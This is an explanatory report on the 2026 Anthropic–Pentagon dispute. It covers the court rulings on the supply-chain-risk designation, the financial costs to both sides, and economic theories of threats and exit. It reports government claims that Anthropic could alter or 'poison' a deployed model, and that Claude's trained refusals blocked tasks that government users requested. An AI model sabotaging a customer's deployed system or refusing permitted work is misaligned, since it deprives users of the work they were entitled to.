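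Lin also found no substance in the technical case against Anthropic. On March 17 Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. Anthropic answered with evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has deployed it. A week later Michael dropped the claim and warned instead about future updates, and by the summer the government's lawyers argued that the company might deliver a "poisoned" model. Lin treated these changes in the government's argument as a sign that its stated reasons were a pretext. The government had audited the Anthropic software it already held and reported no sign of tampering.

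Lin held that Congress had aimed section 3252 at covert acts and hacks, and that a vendor does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The department had also skipped its own safeguards. Its rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote the assessment while he was also negotiating the contract. Although ending the contracts in the usual way was the obvious less intrusive measure, Hegseth told Congress that no such measures were available and did not say which ones he had considered.

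Lin's reasoning is weakest where she concludes that accepting the Pentagon's terms on February 27 would not have saved Anthropic. She took the government to have conceded this when it argued that the company could secretly alter a model whatever its contract said. But Hegseth's ultimatum offered to spare Anthropic if it accepted the terms, and Michael was still trying to close a deal on March 4. Lin accepted that officials might have quietly made a deal after punishing Anthropic in public. Such a deal would undercut the sabotage theory and suggest that the contract terms mattered a great deal to officials.

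Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the government free to end its contracts with the company by lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the section 4713 designation. Its April order compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (Whitford, 2026) reports that the judges pressed both sides at the May argument and that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson used the phrase "spectacular overreach."

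The same panel upheld the exclusion on September 25 by two votes to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent certain actions. Katsas gave the example of making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and he described how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of values. He wrote that the restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks government users requested, and that a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had left the department "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended".

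Lin's ruling presents these facts differently. The refusals she described occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, on the commercial version of Claude. The overseas dispute appears to be the one over an Anthropic executive's question to a software vendor. Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to the use. Katsas's general point still holds, because a model keeps its trained refusals wherever the customer installs it. Anthropic can therefore shape in advance what a model will refuse to do, even if it cannot change the model after deployment.

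The case also depended on the meaning of "manipulate" and "deny". Section 4713 covers the risk that someone will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its use. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind. The majority used ordinary dictionary meanings, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). To manipulate is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to deny is "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires a bad motive. On this reading, a lab that restricts its model's uses through training or contract terms is both controlling the product and declining to allow those uses, so the department could act on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

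The statute gives that reading some support. It refers to "any person" where section 3252 refers to an adversary, and one of the listed acts, extracting data, does not imply malice. But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and readers normally take such a phrase to cover similar acts. Almost every software licence restricts some uses. If such a restriction is enough, the statute reaches most of the industry, limited only by the secretary's judgment that exclusion is necessary and a court's deferential review of that judgment.

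Henderson made this objection in dissent. She read the statute as a response to "nefarious actors" who use deception to carry out subversive acts. Under the majority's definition, she wrote, a contractor is certain to count as a manipulator once it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the department finds unreasonable. She therefore concluded that the statute did not authorize the exclusion, and she did not reach the First Amendment question. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that she thought Anthropic did fall within the definition of a supply chain risk, but this appears to be a mistake, since that view would have left her with no reason to dissent on the statute. CCIA, a technology trade association, and the Reason legal blog post *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) both say she rejected the government's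 reading.

The majority also rejected the retaliation claim that had succeeded in California. It agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that exclusion is a serious harm, but it saw no causal link between them. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the department had given it a contract worth up to $200 million. The department kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay and acted only when the talks failed. The majority wrote, "The nub of this dispute was contractual". The judges also thought the department satisfied due process by promptly telling Anthropic its reasons and then letting the company contest them.

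The two courts disagreed about the government's motive over the same few weeks. The timeline supports the D.C. Circuit, because Anthropic's views were already known and its final refusal came the day before the punishment. Michael's memo supports Lin, because he listed the company's press campaign among his reasons. The best reading may be that the government excluded Anthropic from military systems because of the refusal, and went much further because of the public quarrel. Trump's order reached agencies with no military role, such as the Federal Housing Finance Agency. Lin was reviewing the government's whole response, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion.

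### The government's reasons at full strength

The Pentagon's position is stronger than Hegseth's post made it sound. Commanders need to know before an operation whether their tools will work, and a usage policy with a disputed boundary leaves them in doubt even if the vendor is honest and patriotic. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit, makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. A vendor that can withhold critical technology, alter it or attach conditions to it creates an operational risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. Even an early and critical analysis in Lawfare accepted that Claude raised some real concerns about vendor reliability.

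For example, Michael recalled that in a December 4 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. Lin saw this as an offer of flexibility, since the alternative was no exception at all. An officer trying to stop an incoming attack would see a phone call to a company in San Francisco as an obstacle. Both descriptions are accurate, and the example shows that a ban with emergency exceptions suits military work poorly unless the parties agree on the exceptions beforehand.

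The department also had a reason to go beyond canceling its own contract. Claude reached the military largely through integrators, so an office could drop Anthropic and still depend on its model. Section 4713 lets an agency bar a supplier from subcontracts as well. Lin replied that Michael's memo never mentioned this concern and that ordinary procurement rules already offer ways to deal with risky subcontractors. Her objection is legally sound, because courts judge an agency on the reasons it gave at the time, but it does not solve the practical problem of indirect dependence.

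The government also has a point about testing. Lin relied on the tests that Claude models undergo before approval, but nobody can test a large model on every request, so a refusal that appears only in a rare situation could pass unnoticed. The government conceded that this is true of every lab's models. The argument therefore gives the Pentagon a reason to be careful with all of them but little reason to single out Anthropic, which differed only in that the department did not trust it.

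Together, these reasons justify choosing another vendor and probably justify keeping Claude out of contractors' military work. They are a much weaker justification for a ban at civilian agencies, and they don't justify forbidding contractors to deal with Anthropic in their private business.

### The request for a rehearing

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, either before the same panel or before all its active judges (en banc), according to Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Anthropic argues that the panel's decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even when there is no evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required,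 and that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and with Lin's ruling.

In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) supports the statutory argument, contending that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while the record of Congress's debates points to different threats. Appeals courts rarely grant rehearings. But in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) counts three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch, and expects the judges to take this one too. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case when Morse wrote on November 20. Granting a rehearing would normally cancel the panel's judgment, but the exclusion would remain in force unless the judges also suspended it.

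The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, which put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the two courts disagree, the Supreme Court would have a strong reason to step in, although it could avoid the conflict by pointing out that the statutes differ. Congress does not appear to have given vendors any protection in the meantime. Liccardo's amendment against retaliation, which failed in committee, would have covered a case much like this one.

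### What the case tests

Anthropic used the mildest of the five exits. It refused to sign new terms, and the government ended the relationship. Anthropic did not terminate the existing contract, suspend service or accuse the department of breach. The dispute therefore does not show what would happen to a lab that terminated for breach, the right OpenAI describes. No judge had to consider the duty to proceed or decide whether violating a use ban is a material breach.

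The 2026 dispute tested whether a lab can safely refuse the government, and the result was bad for Anthropic. Google declined to renew its Project Maven contract in 2018 and suffered no legal penalty. Anthropic offered an equally orderly departure, but the government responded with a government-wide ban and a national security label, which Anthropic estimated would cost it billions of dollars in revenue if they took full effect. One difference is that Google was a subcontractor on an experimental project, while Claude was already running on classified networks during a war. Another is that Google left when its contract expired, while Anthropic refused a change to its two-year agreement with more than a year left.

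Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI and Google in 2026 does not isolate the effect of its red lines, because Anthropic also had the most public quarrel with the administration and the model that was hardest to replace. A lab that held the same red lines without publishing essays or giving interviews might have lost only the contract, but no other frontier lab is known to have tried. OpenAI also signed with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline, which made it easier to punish Anthropic than if every lab had refused.

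If the D.C. Circuit's reading survives, it will matter more for labs that host their own models than for Anthropic. The majority found a risk even though Claude Gov ran outside Anthropic's control. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over the safety stack on its classified deployment, so it is both willing and able to enforce limits, in Henderson's phrase, and could do so in the middle of an operation. The Pentagon accepted that arrangement in February but could later decide that the limits are unreasonable. The controls that let a lab enforce a red line without leaving the contract would then be grounds for excluding it.

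A lab that terminated its contract over a proven government breach would be more sympathetic than Anthropic, because the government would have broken the agreement first. That would help the lab in a contract case and might help with a retaliation claim. But under the majority's reading of section 4713, the lab's reasons for cutting off the military would not matter.

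## What leaving costs each side

Losing a Pentagon contract costs a large AI lab very little. It can cost the lab far more if other customers leave because they fear displeasing the government, and officials can influence how many do. The Pentagon must pay to replace the model, which gets cheaper each time it approves another vendor. Both sides' costs changed a great deal during 2026.

### What Anthropic stood to lose

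In July 2025 Anthropic announced a two-year Pentagon agreement with a $200 million ceiling, which averages at most $100 million a year. That is about 1 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year), which was $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Posts $19B in Revenue as Talks With the Pentagon Resume*. The government may have committed much less than the ceiling, since the listing for OpenAI's matching award shows just under $2 million.

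The company's executives expected the government's measures to cost much more than the contract. Three of them gave declarations to the court in March 2026, and Republic World's *Anthropic Executives Say Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales, Harm Reputation* sets out their figures:

- Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs the public sector business, expected to lose more than $150 million a year at once from existing and expected Pentagon contracts. If defense contractors also cut ties, he thought that more than $500 million in expected annual public sector revenue could shrink or disappear.
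- Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, said Anthropic could lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other companies that depend on the Pentagon. Across the whole business, he put the possible loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". He also warned that raising money could become more expensive.
- Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, listed losses and delays that had already begun. A partner switched to a rival model for work at the Food and Drug Administration, which ended an expected $100 million in business. Talks with financial institutions worth about $180 million stalled, a customer paused a $15 million contract, and a financial technology company halved a $10 million one.

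Smith's figures are the most reliable because they describe what customers had already done. They total about $300 million, though much of this was business Anthropic hoped to win but had not yet signed. Rao's figure was a forecast that depended on how many customers would read Hegseth's order as a ban on all dealings with the company. Anthropic also had to persuade a judge that it faced serious harm, which gave it a reason to choose high estimates. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later described the multibillion-dollar loss as one Anthropic feared if the full restrictions stood, and noted that its March injunction had limited the immediate effects.

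At worst, Anthropic could have lost its suppliers as well as sales. Hegseth's post, taken literally, would have required Nvidia to stop selling Anthropic the chips it needs to survive, as Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out. Google and Amazon's cloud business each own at least 10 percent of Anthropic, according to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), and both sell to the military. The government later conceded that it had no power to forbid such dealings, but for several weeks Anthropic could not be sure that its suppliers would ignore the post.

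### Revenue after the designation

Anthropic's annualized revenue then grew rapidly. It reached $19 billion in the first week of March, according to The Deep Dive, which cited Bloomberg. It later passed $30 billion (Quartz, *After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the AI startup sued*) and reached about $81 billion by the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026).

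| Date | Annualized revenue | $100 million a year as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | 1.1% |
| February 2026 | About $14 billion | 0.7% |
| Early March 2026 | $19 billion | 0.5% |
| October 31, 2026 | $81 billion | 0.1% |

Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted profit, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026). If Rao's "multiple billions" meant $5 billion, the loss would have been less than a third of that revenue.

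Growth on this scale shows that Anthropic could afford the penalty, but not how large the penalty was. Sales rose largely because of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and might have risen further without the dispute. The injunction also kept the government's broadest measures from taking effect after March 26, so the revenue figures don't show what a full ban would have done.

In its prospectus for a stock market listing, Anthropic still warns investors of "significant reputational harm" from the dispute, however the lawsuits end, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company also says that customers may delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. Companies have a legal reason to list every plausible risk in a prospectus, so the warning does not show that many customers have done any of these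 things.

A fast-growing lab may be more exposed through its financing than through its sales. Anthropic has committed $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing capacity, and EconoTimes reports that it expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030. With obligations that large, it needs investors and lenders to stay confident, so a government measure that frightened them for even a few months could hurt it more than losing every federal contract.

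### Staff and customers

A lab that crosses a red line risks losing top researchers, who are scarce and can easily find other jobs. Google gave up Project Maven in 2018 under pressure from its staff. In 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. In California, 38 people who work in AI also supported Anthropic, telling Judge Lin that the government's actions would discourage open debate among the people who understand the technology best.

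This support did not stop their employers from signing. OpenAI had already made its deal when the briefs arrived, and Google accepted similar terms the month after the California case began. Public backlash did lead OpenAI to add its surveillance language to the deal three days after signing. At Anthropic, the pressure seems to have favored refusal. The company said dropping the two limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". In a staff memo published by The Information, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater".

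More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it, while many consumers apparently started using Claude because of the dispute or the publicity. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store in early March, according to Parameter, though the site gives little evidence about what caused the rise. A lab that sells mainly to consumers might therefore gain from a public refusal, while one that sells mainly to banks and defense contractors would probably lose. Anthropic did both kinds of business, so its revenue does not show how large each effect was.

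### How long the Pentagon took to replace Claude

At the end of February 2026, Claude was the only frontier model running on the Pentagon's classified networks. Fortune (2026) reported that the military was using it to process intelligence and targeting data in the war with Iran. Much of this work ran through Palantir's Maven Smart System, which had more than 100,000 users by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Anthropic also listed operational planning, simulation and cyber operations among Claude's military uses.

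The Pentagon found substitutes quickly but took much longer to install them. By March 9, ten days after the deadline, officials had cleared OpenAI's and xAI's models for classified systems (OPB, *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label*, 2026). In mid-June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). On August 31 it added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to its GenAI.mil platform, where Gemini was already available (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

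On September 10, Emil Michael said the classified migration was about 90 percent complete and the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By October 5 the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to a BBC report in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The process took just over seven months, overrunning the department's 180-day deadline by about a month.

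Officials have described the switch as painless. Michael said that troops using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the replacement had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had an interest in saying so, since Michael led the failed negotiations and Palantir sells Maven. Toh and Mullins were less sure in late October that the department had found an adequate replacement.

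An official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that it did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the government's software, which lacked access for agents and email, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models.

The military also never faced a sudden loss of service. Anthropic offered a handover, and it could not shut down the copies of Claude that the military already held. If Anthropic had tried to withdraw, the administration was reportedly ready to use "government powers" to keep the technology until it had a replacement. Anthropic's departure was therefore much easier for the Pentagon than its dependence on Claude suggests. A lab that hosts its own model could cause more disruption by leaving, which would give officials a stronger reason to stop it.

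### The hold-up problem

When one side of a deal becomes dependent on the other, the other can demand better terms, which economists call the hold-up problem. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian analyzed it in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978). In their example, a printer installs a press and serves a publisher for $5,500 a day, while the next-best customer would pay only $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can push the price down almost to $3,500, because the printer has made an investment that is worth less to anyone else.

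Each side could accuse the other of hold-up in 2026. The Pentagon had built Claude into its systems, and officials thought Anthropic was using that dependence to gain a veto over military operations. Anthropic had built special models for government customers under a usage policy that the Pentagon later demanded it abandon. Because that policy had been in place from the start, Anthropic was not using the Pentagon's dependence to gain anything new. The Pentagon had a stronger case about the future, since a sole supplier could later have asked for more.

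The usual remedy is a second supplier, and the Pentagon adopted it. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because the leading lab can change from month to month. If a department can move its work among several models, losing any one vendor does less harm, and each vendor has less bargaining power to defend its red lines.

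### A $600 million threat

These costs affect a lab's threat to leave. Suppose a contract is worth $100 million a year to a lab, about what Anthropic's ceiling allowed. If the lab leaves, it loses that income for a year and faces a 25 percent chance of government punishment that costs it $2 billion. The expected cost of leaving is $100 million plus 25 percent of $2 billion, or $600 million.

The lab will leave only if crossing its red line would cost it more than leaving would. If crossing the line would lead 40 senior researchers to resign, at $5 million each to replace, and angry subscribers to cancel $200 million in subscriptions, it would cost the lab $400 million. If leaving would cost more than that, officials who know these numbers will expect the lab to stay, whatever it says in public.

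The contract accounts for only $100 million of the $600 million, so the result depends mainly on the penalty. The table shows the expected cost of leaving for different penalties and probabilities that the government imposes them.

| Penalty | 10% chance | 25% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| $500 million | $150 million | $225 million | $350 million |
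| $1 billion | $200 million | $350 million | $600 million |
| $2 billion | $300 million | $600 million | $1.1 billion |
| $5 billion | $600 million | $1.35 billion | $2.6 billion |

The lab in the example, which would lose $400 million by crossing its red line, would leave if it faced a 25 percent chance of a $1 billion penalty. It would also leave if the penalty stayed at $2 billion but courts reduced the chance of it to 10 percent. Legal protection against retaliation therefore makes a lab's threat to leave more credible, even if the lab never goes to court. A ruling that widens the government's power to exclude suppliers has the opposite effect.

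A lab's founders may refuse to cross a red line for reasons other than money, in which case an estimate of what crossing it would cost them has to include how much money they would give up to avoid it. Anthropic's refusal in February gives some indication of that amount. Hegseth had already told the company exactly what he might do, and its finance chief soon put the possible damage in the billions. Its leaders may have valued the two limits very highly, or they may have thought that Hegseth was bluffing or that a court would stop him. The refusal alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

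A lab's ability to pay matters too. At Anthropic's October revenue, $600 million is less than three days of sales, but at the end of 2025 it would have been more than three weeks. A smaller lab with the same principles might not survive the same gamble.

After Trump and Hegseth announced their orders on February 27, Anthropic had less to lose by holding firm, because the government had already imposed the penalties. Its main offer became relief from them. Michael was still trying to reach a deal with Amodei on March 4, which suggests that he saw some value in offering that relief.

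#### The government's side

Even if officials believe a lab will leave, they will accept its red line only if losing the lab would be worse for them than living with the limit. Suppose replacing the model would cost the Pentagon $500 million in new software, retraining and months of weaker performance, and officials value the uses they would give up at $300 million. If they are certain the lab will leave, they should accept the limit.

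Officials are rarely certain that a lab will leave. If they see a 50 percent chance of it, the expected cost of holding out is $250 million, which is less than the $300 million cost of conceding. Accepting the limit makes sense only if they put the chance above 60 percent. If rivals become available and the replacement cost falls from $500 million to $200 million, officials should hold out even when they are sure the lab will leave.

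This is roughly what changed in 2026, although nobody has published the real figures. In late February the Pentagon had one frontier model on classified networks when it had a war to fight. By autumn it had several vendors and experience of switching. If a lab refused today as Anthropic did, the Pentagon would lose much less.

Conceding can also weaken a side's position in later negotiations, which the example leaves out. If the Pentagon accepts one lab's ban, the other companies on its classified networks may ask for the same terms, so officials may refuse even a limit that would hardly affect them. A lab that gives way will likewise find it harder to convince anyone that it will hold firm the next time.

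### Making a threat more believable

Economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) explains why a negotiator may gain by limiting his own choices. In one example, a house is worth $20,000 to one buyer and $15,000 to everyone else. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller should then accept $16,000, because the forfeit would make any higher price a loss for the buyer. The commitment works only if the seller knows about it and the buyer cannot undo it.

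A lab's published red line is a weak commitment by that standard, because the lab can delete it, as Google did in 2025. A stronger commitment would impose a cost that the lab cannot avoid. For example, the lab could promise that if it ever permits a prohibited use, it will pay its staff a large sum or let other customers cancel without penalty. Anthropic has shown some willingness to give up money for principle. It says it lost "several hundred million dollars in revenue" by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. But that decision pleased the US government, so it is weak evidence of how much revenue Anthropic would give up to defy that government.

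Publicity can also raise the penalty for leaving. Amodei's public statement that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's terms made it embarrassing for him to back down, as Schelling's theory recommends. Michael then listed the company's press campaign among his reasons for calling it a risk. In the example, suppose that a public promise adds $200 million to the cost of crossing the line but raises the chance of a $2 billion penalty from 25 to 50 percent. The expected cost of leaving rises by $500 million, which exceeds the $200 million, so the announcement makes the lab's threat less credible. A private commitment that officials can verify, such as a clause in the lab's contracts with other customers, would avoid some of this added cost.

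Schelling also observed that a large threat is hard to believe, but a person can often divide it into smaller ones and carry out the first few to make the rest believable. A lab could do this by blocking one disputed use, then withholding the next model version, and terminating the contract only if the violations continued. Each step would cost the lab less than leaving and give officials a chance to respond. The government could treat even the first step as a breach unless the contract permitted it.

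**Low dependence on government money** protects a lab less than it seems to. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) urged Anthropic to grow faster among companies with no ties to government contracts, which would reduce its losses if the Pentagon or its contractors left. But Anthropic's federal revenue was already small in February, and the danger came from customers, chip suppliers and investors with their own reasons to stay on good terms with Washington. A lab should therefore count how much of its business depends on companies that depend on the government. The government also has other powers over a lab, such as export controls. In June, according to Fortune, Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against one.

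Joint terms across labs would do the most to change what leaving costs each side. If every frontier lab insisted on the same two bans, the Pentagon could not replace one lab with another, and punishing all of them would hurt the government too. But each lab gains by signing while the others hold out, and OpenAI signed within hours of Anthropic's deadline. Before the deadline, Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had pointed out that Meta, Google and xAI were willing to go along with the Pentagon's policy, according to Fortune (2026).

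Antitrust law is another obstacle to labs acting together. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C. refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave in within two weeks, but in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal price fixing. Labs that agreed on use limits rather than prices would have a better defense, though few general counsels would want to test it against a hostile administration. Each lab could more safely adopt similar limits on its own, or ask Congress to write them into law.

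Agreeing on a wind-down in advance makes the lab easier to replace, which weakens its threat to leave. It also removes the risk of a sudden cutoff, which should make punishment less likely and harder to justify. Anthropic offered a transition several times and was punished anyway, so an unconditional offer seems to give a lab little protection. In a better bargain, the lab would promise months of continued service, and the agency would promise in return not to exclude it from other work for leaving over a listed use.

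In *Credible Commitments* (1983), Oliver Williamson, an economist who studied how companies make deals they cannot fully enforce, compared this kind of exchange to handing over a hostage, meaning something the giver would lose by breaking the deal. He warned against hostages that the holder would like to keep. In his example, a king who loves two daughters equally should send the less beautiful one, because the captor will be less tempted to keep her.

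In 2026 the government could cut Anthropic off from the whole federal market, and Anthropic had no comparable leverage. An agency could correct this imbalance by agreeing to forfeit a sum, say $50 million, if it broke a use ban. The contract should send the money to a neutral third party, because paying it to the lab would give the lab a reason to make false accusations.

### Does leaving hand the work to a less careful vendor?

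A common argument against leaving is that the work continues without the people most worried about it. Past cases support this. Palantir took a leading role in Project Maven after Google left, and ChatGPT and Grok replaced Claude on military systems under looser limits than Anthropic wanted. If the same surveillance happens with another company's model, the refusing lab has lost money and influence without protecting anyone.

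The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) argues that people who dislike what an organization does can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. He began with Nigeria's railways, which stayed inefficient despite competition from trucks. The customers who cared most about good service switched to trucks, so the railway lost its sharpest critics. Because public money covered its losses, their departure put little pressure on it to improve. The Pentagon is in a similar position when an AI lab leaves, because it can pay for another vendor but loses the supplier most likely to object.

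Hirschman also saw that some people cannot fully escape an organization's effects by leaving it. A citizen who leaves a school system still lives among the people it educates, and an official who resigns over a war still lives with the war's consequences. Such people may stay because they expect things to get worse without them. He thought this reasoning could trap them, since their reason to stay grows stronger as the organization behaves worse. A lab that justifies staying this way should therefore decide beforehand what would make it leave.

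The argument also assumes that a lab has some influence if it stays. Under the "all lawful uses" terms Anthropic rejected, Anthropic would have had no contractual limit on the two uses, and it could not see the military's prompts. Its remaining influence would have come from training future models and talking to officials. A lab that runs its own filters and has engineers working with military staff would lose more influence by leaving. OpenAI says it does both, so the case for staying is stronger for OpenAI than it was for Anthropic.

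Leaving can also give the companies that stay more influence. OpenAI improved its surveillance terms within days of Anthropic's refusal, while the press and its own users were comparing the two companies. Probably no one would have read OpenAI's contract so closely if Anthropic had quietly signed.

The effect of a less capable replacement depends on what the lab objects to. Amodei's main worry about autonomous weapons was that current models make too many mistakes. A less reliable replacement may accidentally kill more people, which is a good reason for the lab to stay. His worry about mass surveillance was that it would work too well. A weaker model would limit that harm. By late 2026 the gap between the leading labs was small enough that neither effect would be large.
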